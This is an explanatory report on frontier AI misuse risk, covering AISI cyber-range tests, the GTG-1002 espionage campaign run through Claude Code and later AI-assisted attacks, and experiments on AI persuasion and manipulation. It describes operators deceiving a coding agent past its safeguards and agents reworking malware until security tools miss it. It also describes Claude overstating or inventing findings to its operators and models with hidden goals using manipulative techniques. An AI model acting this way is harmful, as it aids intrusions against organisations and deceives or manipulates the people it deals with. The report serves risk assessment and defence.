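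A higher token limit would have raised some of these scores. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models were still making progress as they approached the 100-million-token limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, and the newer Mythos Preview had levelled off near the top. For a model between these two, the score depends partly on the limit AISI chose, and a state or a large criminal group could pay for more tokens.

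### What ten attempts can establish

A success rate from ten attempts is very uncertain. One standard way to express this is the Wilson interval, which gives the underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If p is the observed share of successes in n attempts, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 3 successes in 10 it runs from about 11 to 60%, and for 6 in 10 from about 31 to 83%.

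The intervals overlap considerably, but that doesn't prove the two rates are equal. A more direct check is to pool the two versions' results, nine successes in twenty attempts, and split them randomly into two groups of ten. The groups then differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time. "The Last Ones" therefore gives only weak evidence that the newer Mythos Preview was better than the older one. Cooling Tower adds some more evidence, because the older version never finished it.

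The difference between a 30% and a 60% success rate matters less when an attacker can start again. Over five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 83% at the lower rate and 99% at the higher.

It is tempting to work backwards from the overall rate to the reliability of each step. Suppose that all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, and that the agent had to get every one right first time. A 30% chance of finishing would then require a success rate q per step such that

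q³² = 0.3, so q = 0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963.

That is about 96% per step, but the agents can retry, so each try can succeed less often than that. With three tries at each step, an agent reaches 96.3% if each try succeeds 67% of the time. With ten tries, 28% is enough, so an agent that fails on most tries can still finish a 32-step attack, as long as failing has no consequences.

In a defended network, each failed attempt risks detection. The agent with ten tries per step would make about 70 failed attempts during a typical successful run. If each failure had a 1% chance of getting the agent caught and removed, its success rate would fall from 30% to about 15%. With a 5% chance, it would fall to about 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the lack of defenders is a much bigger gap in the test than it might appear.

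The assumption that all steps are equally hard is also wrong. If Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed three runs, its seven unfinished runs must have averaged about 18 steps. With a 96% chance of success at every step, they would have averaged about 12. A few hard steps probably account for most of the failures. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. When a single obstacle holds models back, a modest improvement in the next model can make its score jump suddenly.

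### Task length at 80% reliability

A handful of ranges is too few to establish a trend, so AISI measures the trend on its larger suite of narrow tasks, in which models must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. Its measure works like METR's time horizon but requires an 80% success rate instead of 50%. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

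On a curve like METR's with β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget on the range, so that it can compare models from different years. With this limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate, for the period since late 2024, had fallen to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Leaving out any single model moves the newer estimate only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* summarises a separate study by the research firm Lyptus, which tested ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.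 AISI also calculated 4.2 months from METR's software tasks. The exact pace is uncertain, but all these recent estimates are well under a year.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both far above the trend. It is impossible to tell how far, because AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and all six every time once AISI lifted the token limit. Without that limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. In May, AISI took no position on whether the two models were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

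### A network with no planted route

AISI had meanwhile spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences, which include encrypted internal traffic, a separate machine for administrators and software that watches for attacks. Nobody deliberately built in a route for attackers. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

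On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved the company network simulation. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. An infrastructure fault cut off its twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The 95% Wilson interval for 12 successes in 12 runs starts at about 76%, so luck is not a plausible explanation. AISI had revised its forecasts upwards all year and progress still exceeded them, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

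The five hours in Engadget's headline was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both models received only an objective, which was to recover an administrator's credential from the research division. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Recognising familiar exercises would have helped much less here than it might on a range with a planted sequence of weaknesses.

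Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no people or AI systems responding to alerts, and the testers had to turn off one important Windows defence for technical reasons. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no users. A setup error left the models closer to the protected systems than AISI had intended, so the results mostly concern what happens once an intruder is inside. AISI plans to run separate tests starting outside and inside the network.

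Other features may have held the models back. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide might improve the results. That is a fair description of the models' technical skill. It is less clearly true of their chances against a real company, where they would still face a security team even with a better scaffold.

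The security lab Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averages 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, the skill that matters most against a watchful defender, Astra averages 52%, compared with 51% for Sol.

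Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and in one of its suites Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a more worrying account from the company's own experts. With no expert guidance, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely deployed browser and in a hardened operating system, and built working attacks on both. Targets described as "hardened" evidently vary in difficulty. In the browser test, Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, against a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

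### From one network to mass harm

A range score reflects an attack on one small company. To cause mass harm, an attacker would have to attack many similar companies, or a few that many people depend on.

Many real networks are probably weak enough for AI models to compromise. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it is possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some share of British enterprise networks on their own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. Suppose an attacker spent $168 on each of 10,000 networks and got into 2% of them. The attacker would spend $1.68 million on 200 intrusions, or $8,400 each, which is cheap if the average victim loses $1 million. But the total damage would be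 $200 million, whereas the experts in the survey put the catastrophic level at $100 billion. Reaching that level one company at a time would take 100,000 such intrusions.

A single flaw in shared software can expose every organisation that relies on it, and an attacker has to discover the flaw only once. One of the flaws that Astra found in Irregular's tests, for example, would let someone without an account read and alter any data in a widely used cloud database system. An attack on a hospital or utility could also do far more damage than the average intrusion. And an agent that can break into machines may be able to copy itself onto them, so an attacker would not have to launch each run.

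The harm also depends on how quickly organisations install fixes. Attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, and models are now good at using that information. ExploitBench, a public benchmark, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, together with their fixes, and measures how close it comes to a working attack. Astra got full marks. OpenAI suspects that Astra remembered some of these flaws, so it built a private version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On that version, Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Haigh now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. Fast patching can't stop attacks through flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about, so organisations also need monitoring and a way to isolate affected machines.

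The attacker also needs access to both the target and a capable model. In "The Last Ones", the attacker starts with access to the target. Real intruders do get in, and The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but doesn't say how much the AI contributed. Access to the model is easier to control, because the developer of a closed model can monitor its users, block their requests and ban them. The released versions of Astra also have safeguards that AISI's copies lacked.

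### How long the closed models stay ahead

Those controls stop being effective once an equally capable open-weight model exists, because anyone can run it privately and train away its refusals. In July AISI estimated that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched February's Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks, but on the range it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also did little to draw out the open models' full ability, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

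How Kimi K3 compares with other models depends on the test. It completed "The Last Ones" once, a little over three months after AISI reported the first completion by any model. It completed about as many steps on average as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier. In ExploitBench, however, it did not gain full control of the target program on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so on about 20. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and that Moonshot later released the weights for others to run.

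Open models are also cheaper. A full run on "The Last Ones" cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, compared with $85 for Opus. DeepSeek's model got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its low success rate matters less because an attacker could run it about seventy times for the price of one Opus run.

Haigh expects open models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, the lag would end between January and March 2027. This forecast extrapolates from models that came before the big jumps, and AISI warned in July that its estimate of the lag didn't predict whether open models would repeat the advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 did poorly at writing exploits, which suggests that some newer abilities may take longer to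 copy.

### Whether defenders gain as much

On an optimistic view, better models should help defenders as much as attackers, since both need to find flaws. Defenders also have some advantages, such as being able to read their own source code and configuration and to rehearse attacks on their own systems as often as they like. As long as open models lag behind closed ones, defenders can also use the best closed models without the restrictions that developers impose on suspicious customers. In one AISI project, a model used under £150 of tokens to find a five-step route by which an ordinary user of a cloud system could reach other people's data. AISI's engineers thought that a routine review would probably have missed the route. OpenAI had Astra write reports and fixes for the flaws it found in its browser and operating-system tests, and passed the findings to the maintainers.

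*That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, gives the usual reply that defenders must patch everything while an attacker needs only one success. An organisation with 300 systems, each with a 99% chance of being up to date, has a 95% chance of leaving at least one exposed. A model can find flaws in an afternoon, but somebody still has to test the fix, install it and restart a machine that people are using. Some old systems can't be patched at all. Haigh concedes that none of his advice is new, which suggests that not knowing what to do was never the main problem.

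The reply holds for getting into the network. Once the intruder is inside, the defender can gain the advantage, because they need to notice only one of the many steps the attacker must complete. If each of 32 steps had an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm that somebody acted on, the defenders would catch 81% of attacks before the end. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on evasion were middling, so the inside of the network is the most promising place to resist it. But an alarm helps only if someone responds before the agent finishes, and Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy, if started at the close of business, would finish before midnight.

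Defenders as a group may therefore gain as much as attackers while many individual organisations lose. A bank with a round-the-clock security team can use the new models to find and address its weak points. A small hospital that has no such team and runs equipment too old to patch faces stronger attackers but gets little of the benefit. The NCSC advises replacing unpatchable internet-facing systems or taking them offline, and assuming until then that an intruder may already be inside.

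## An espionage campaign run with an AI coding agent

In AISI's hardest test, the models had no safeguards and nobody was watching the network. An attacker who uses a commercial model against a real company has to get past both the developer's safeguards and the victim's defences. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that did this for a while with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, spent ten days investigating it and banning accounts, and disclosed it in November.

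The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but gave no exact number. If a handful means three to six, the group got into about 10 to 20% of its targets.

Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as Chinese and state-sponsored. It expresses "high confidence" in this attribution in its shorter online summary, but doesn't set out the grounds there or in the full report. The full report describes a well-resourced, professionally coordinated operation and mentions signs that the group later handed its access to other teams. Those features fit a state service, but they don't point to a particular country. Anthropic's own *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also says that sophistication no longer reliably shows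 who is behind an operation. Anthropic may have had better evidence that it couldn't publish, in which case readers have to take the attribution on trust.

### Who did what

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases.

| Phase | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Very little | Chose the targets and started the campaign |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the targets' systems, several targets at a time | Gave general direction |
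| Finding weaknesses | Found flaws, wrote attacks and tested them | Approved the move to a real attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected login details and worked out what they opened | Reviewed the login details and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take in the end |
| Documentation | Recorded the whole operation | Apparently passed access to other teams |

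The operators had also built a scaffold that connected Claude to ordinary security tools and kept track of each attack over several days. They got Claude to cooperate by misrepresenting who they were and what the work was for. Claude supplied most of the technical skill and could work on many targets at once. The operators decided whom to attack and when to take a risk.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. It based the estimate on the operation's speed, request volume and activity patterns, but doesn't say what unit of work it counted. If the unit is a request sent to a target, an ordinary network scanner without AI would also do nearly all the work. Counted by time, the humans' share was even smaller than Anthropic's estimate. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and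 exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes, roughly 3 to 4% of the total, reviewing and approving the result.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down. It often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. For example, it claimed to have login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic treats these mistakes as hallucinations, meaning errors rather than deception, and considers them an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks because the operators had to check everything.

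This obstacle is probably smaller for some tasks than for others. Software can check whether a password works, but judging whether a stolen document is valuable takes someone who knows the subject. By 2026, one criminal group described in Anthropic's later report was routinely re-testing its agents' findings to confirm that they gave working access before accepting them.

### The objections

Many security researchers were unconvinced. According to CyberScoop, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic described things attackers could already do with existing tools and gave outsiders little they could verify. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports a suspicion that Anthropic had played down how much humans contributed. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, another researcher, Daniel Card, called the disclosure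 "a marketing stunt".

The most practical complaint was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's computers, that other organisations can look for in their own records. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without them, defenders can't tell whether the same group attacked them too. SC Media notes that such claims are usually also corroborated by third-party validation and statements from government agencies, which can take time, but Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 contains neither.

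The charge that the report is marketing is harder to assess. In it, Anthropic recommends AI for cyber defence, which it sells. But it also admits that spies used its product to break into major companies and government agencies, which would be an unusual way to promote it. The company did overstate one detail. Its summary first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, and a day later Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

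Anthropic largely concedes the facts on novelty. It says the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools and its custom software mostly connected them. In its view, the new element was that an agent chose and ran the tools. Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration has replaced technical skill as what separates high-risk from low-risk actors. That is a reasonable reply, though it comes from the same company and relies on the same private data. Beaumont's point is also partly reassuring, because existing defences should still work against familiar techniques if organisations can apply them fast enough.

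Anthropic's 2026 report includes indicators for several groups. The FBI and Google have also described attackers using agents in similar ways. Their accounts make the GTG-1002 story considerably more believable, but they concern other operations, so they can't confirm its details.

### How much difference the AI made

Even if every detail is right, the campaign doesn't show how much the group would have achieved without Claude. Researchers call this difference uplift. Anthropic defines it as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and looks at the speed, scale and depth of the operation. For a given group over a given period,

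uplift = expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI,

where "without AI" should mean with the best other tools available to the group. GTG-1002 provides one observation of the first term and none of the second.

Suppose the group broke into five organisations. If the same people would have broken into two in the same time by conventional means, Claude added three intrusions. If they would have broken into all five but needed an extra month, Claude saved them a month. If they would have concentrated on the five most valuable targets and broken into four, Claude might have added very little.

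The 80 to 90% figure isn't enough to settle this, but it suggests an upper limit on the labour saved. If the humans would otherwise have done everything by hand, cutting their share to between 10 and 20% would let each of them handle five to ten times as much work. But scanners and password crackers already automate a lot of hacking. If they would have done half the work anyway, the gain falls to between 2.5 and 5 times, and checking Claude's false claims would reduce it further.

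In a capability test, AISI knows about every attempt, including the failures, and can repeat the test with another model. The test can't show whether attackers will use the model, get past its safeguards and succeed against an organisation that is trying to keep them out. GTG-1002 shows that some will, but Anthropic sees only what attackers do with Claude, and only in the campaigns it detects.

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Researchers would randomly assign comparable teams to use either the agent or ordinary tools only, then have them attack the same simulated networks with live defenders. They would compare how many networks each group compromised, how quickly, how deeply and at what cost. Novices and experts would need separate trials, because the agent may mainly make experts faster but enable novices to carry out attacks they otherwise couldn't. Each trial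 would need many teams. If 10% of teams succeed without the agent and 30% with it, researchers need about 62 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

Real campaigns could provide weaker but cheaper evidence. Investigators could compare a group's victims and working speed before and after it adopted AI, and check whether groups that didn't adopt it changed in the same way. They would need the developer's logs and forensic records from the group's targets, including those that kept the attackers out. Bans might also show how much a group depended on AI. If its activity fell when it lost its accounts and recovered once it had another model, the size of the drop would indicate the degree of dependence.

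Anthropic concluded from the 2025 campaign that less experienced groups may now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. The campaign is poor evidence for that, because Anthropic itself described the group that ran it, GTG-1002, as well-resourced and state-sponsored.

### Spies, criminals and a lone activist in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 report has better evidence about attackers with fewer resources. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In all the cyber cases, the attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Mythos and Fable models, so these cases don't show what attackers could do with the models that did best on the cyber ranges.

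A single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14 of them. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen access keys, which let the activist use AI at other customers' expense and hide among their traffic. The activist also built a search engine for people affiliated with a political movement and filled it with tens of millions of rows of leaked and stolen data. Anthropic thinks a campaign like this would have needed a team of skilled operators a year earlier. That is plausible, but it is a judgement made without an observed earlier case for comparison, and the activist may have been an unusually good programmer.

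Criminals gained access to many victims by attacking their shared suppliers. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for data theft and extortion, broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

A Russian espionage operation, which Anthropic links to the group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. This time Anthropic gave some grounds for its attribution, including an operator's language and handle, the choice of targets and consistency with public reporting. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. This weakens one of the defenders' main advantages.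 Security firms could measure how much AI sped up the group's work by comparing how long it took to replace detected malware before and after it started using AI.

How much work agents do in an operation is a poor guide to the damage it causes. In the Russian case, a human made each targeting decision, and Anthropic says that humans directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious compromises in its report.

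Attackers whom Anthropic bans from Claude have other options. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes a free scaffold for security testing that attackers have misused since at least August 2026. ARTEX works with models from many developers. Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, were the most common on the attacker-controlled copies that researchers analysed. The original developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies still circulate.

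According to the FBI, some intrusions with ARTEX went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In the first version of its alert, the FBI also said that an attack on users of a cloud backup service had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer accounts. The text in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, has "attempted sign-ins" instead, a much weaker claim. Readers should be similarly cautious about agents' own reports. According to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*, Amazon recorded ARTEX agents on decoy systems but said it couldn't verify the agents' reports of what they had achieved elsewhere.

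According to the FBI alert, ARTEX produces a lot of conspicuous traffic, and security software blocked some of its attempts to move deeper into a network. But defenders may still have too little time to respond. In December, Microsoft linked a similar framework to a break-in at an internet provider in which the attacker compromised three servers within 13 minutes (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026).

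In November, Google reported the most autonomous attack system. Its analysts found a server with agents that studied newly released software fixes, wrote attacks on the flaws those fixes addressed and launched them without human involvement, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The server also held data stolen from victims. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google didn't say how many organisations the operator had attacked, or establish that the stolen data came from the agents' attacks.

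*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public catalogue, lists 177 reported attacks with known or suspected AI use in 2026 up to 17 November, up from 80 in all of 2025. The share in which AI itself carried out attack work rose from 16% to 45%. Some of the increase may come from investigators looking harder after GTG-1002. Only about a fifth of the catalogue's 289 cases since 2023 have reports from two or more independent publishers.

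Most of the harm in these cases is theft and extortion, with losses far below the expert survey's $100 billion threshold for catastrophe. Anthropic expects autonomy to change the cost of an attack much more than the possible payoff. An attack is financially worthwhile when p × V > c, where p is the chance of success, V the value of the victim to the attacker and c the cost. If agents cut c to a tenth, victims worth a tenth as much become profitable, including many small organisations with no security staff that criminals used to ignore.

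## Persuasion experiments with AI and expert humans

Researchers have tested AI persuasion in large randomised experiments, whereas the GTG-1002 campaign had no comparison group to show what it would have achieved without Claude. In these experiments, AI models argued with people by text, so researchers know fairly precisely how far one conversation moves opinions. They know much less about what happens outside an experiment, and whether such conversations could cause harm on a very large scale. The best measurements come from two studies led by Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and AISI.

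### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Science* in December 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular stance, and then rated it again. The researchers used 707 stances, balanced between left and right, on subjects such as healthcare, immigration and defence. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

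A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, so if the control group ends at 50 and the other group at 60, the effect is 10 points. Everyone could have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of them by 50 and the rest not at all, so a 10-point effect doesn't mean that 10% of people changed their minds.

Much of the effect doesn't depend on conversation. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the model moved people only 2.9 points more than that.

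| Change | Gain (points) | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same method, companies' own models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
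| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Larger models were more persuasive when all had the same chat training. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, size made no reliable difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, although both are probably much larger. Among the most advanced models, post-training (the training developers do after the main phase) seems to matter more than size.

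Hackenburg and colleagues also tried post-training models to be more persuasive. Teaching models to imitate 9,000 highly persuasive conversations produced no detectable gain. In a second method, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a separate model that predicts how much a reply will persuade the listener. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This method raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

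Someone who wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need a leading company's model, and can avoid its safeguards. They need a large set of conversations in which changes of opinion were measured, which is expensive to collect. AISI doesn't share most transcripts from Hackenburg's later study, partly because people could use them to train persuasive models.

The small gain from personal information is surprising, because many people fear AI mainly as a way to tailor propaganda to individuals. Some versions of the models were given the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and others were also given nine facts such as age and party. No method of using this information added more than a point. But these were single conversations between strangers. A chatbot that has talked to someone for months has far more information about them, and the experiment didn't measure how much that would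 help.

Appeals to evidence did better than psychological techniques. Moral reframing, which connects an argument to the listener's values, did worse than the bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. So did deep canvassing, which relies on listening and exchanging personal stories. Each extra checkable factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, and 75% among companies' own models. These are correlations, since the researchers didn't vary the number of claims on its own.

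### More claims and more false ones

Models that made more claims also tended to get more of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

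The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30%) would be inaccurate. The average conversation in the study had fewer than one inaccurate claim.

The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. In one condition, the researchers told a model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether false claims make a model more persuasive.

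### Debate champions and professional canvassers

The second study compared models with people who are good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The paper first appeared in June 2026 under a slightly different title. It is a preprint and, unlike the first study, has not been peer-reviewed by a journal, but the team registered its plans for all four experiments in advance.

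The strongest human opponents were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten British policy issues for the contest. The researchers paid them for an average of eight hours' preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The other opponents were randomly chosen members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations with the public.

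A website randomly assigned each participant to a human or an AI model and didn't reveal which. The models included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, all instructed to use facts and evidence. A typical conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. This time, the control group also talked to a chatbot, but about a neutral subject.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
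|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 debaters returned for two four-hour sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but their one-point improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual in the first two experiments reliably beat the AI average.

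The AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed. The estimated difference in persuasiveness was zero, with a 95% interval of 1.7 points either way. Normally, the models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The limits cut the models' claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, so their advantage apparently came from making more arguments rather than choosing or phrasing them better.

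Some rules of the experiment made this advantage larger than it might be elsewhere. The humans couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, so a campaign office with a good file of stock answers would be faster. The canvassers had to type, although they presumably got most of their experience by talking, and nobody in the study tried to persuade a friend. The result is strong evidence about live text conversations between strangers, and a chatbot would usually reach voters in a similar way.

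The fourth experiment measured donations. Each of the 2,888 participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, or to a chatbot about an unrelated topic. People who talked to Claude gave about 21 pence more than those who discussed an unrelated topic, and people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

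That makes Claude about three times as effective as the canvassers. The ratio is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the difference of nearly 15 pence is reliable. The experiment shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they tell researchers. However, the participants had only just been given the pound, so their choice was very different from a decision that costs someone their savings.

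In September 2026 the team contacted everyone again. Among the 2,782 people who answered the opinion questions, typically ten months after their conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after four and a half months. The first study had found that a larger share of GPT-4o's effect remained, between 36 and 42%, but after only a month.

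### Telling manipulation from honest argument

These effects don't by themselves show that a model did anything wrong, since persuasion includes honest argument. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) separates fair from unfair influence by how it works. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons that the listener can examine and reject. Manipulation gets around the listener's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The paper treats deception as one kind of manipulation.

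Under this definition, manipulation wrongs people even if it fails or happens to lead them to a good decision. The authors call this "process harm" and distinguish it from "outcome harm", which depends on what the person ends up believing or doing. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative practices only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

Akbulut and colleagues measured both with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. One group talked to a model with a hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques. A second group talked to a model with the same hidden goal but with instructions not to deceive anyone or make things up. A third group read cards with one-sided information instead of talking to a model.

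In the policy conversations, the researchers used another AI model to check replies for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model given manipulative instructions and 8.8% of replies from the model without them. The 8.8% figure measures propensity, because nobody had asked that model to use the techniques, although the researchers had given it a covert aim that an ordinary chatbot wouldn't have.

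Instructing the model to manipulate made surprisingly little difference. On public policy, both models changed more beliefs than the cards did, but the manipulative model was not significantly more effective than the other. On investments, the manipulative model was better at strengthening beliefs people already leaned towards, but not at reversing them. On supplements, it reversed more beliefs, while the model without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening them. Results in India also differed from those in the UK and US in most comparisons. A developer that tests manipulation on one subject in one country could therefore easily draw the wrong conclusions about other subjects and countries.

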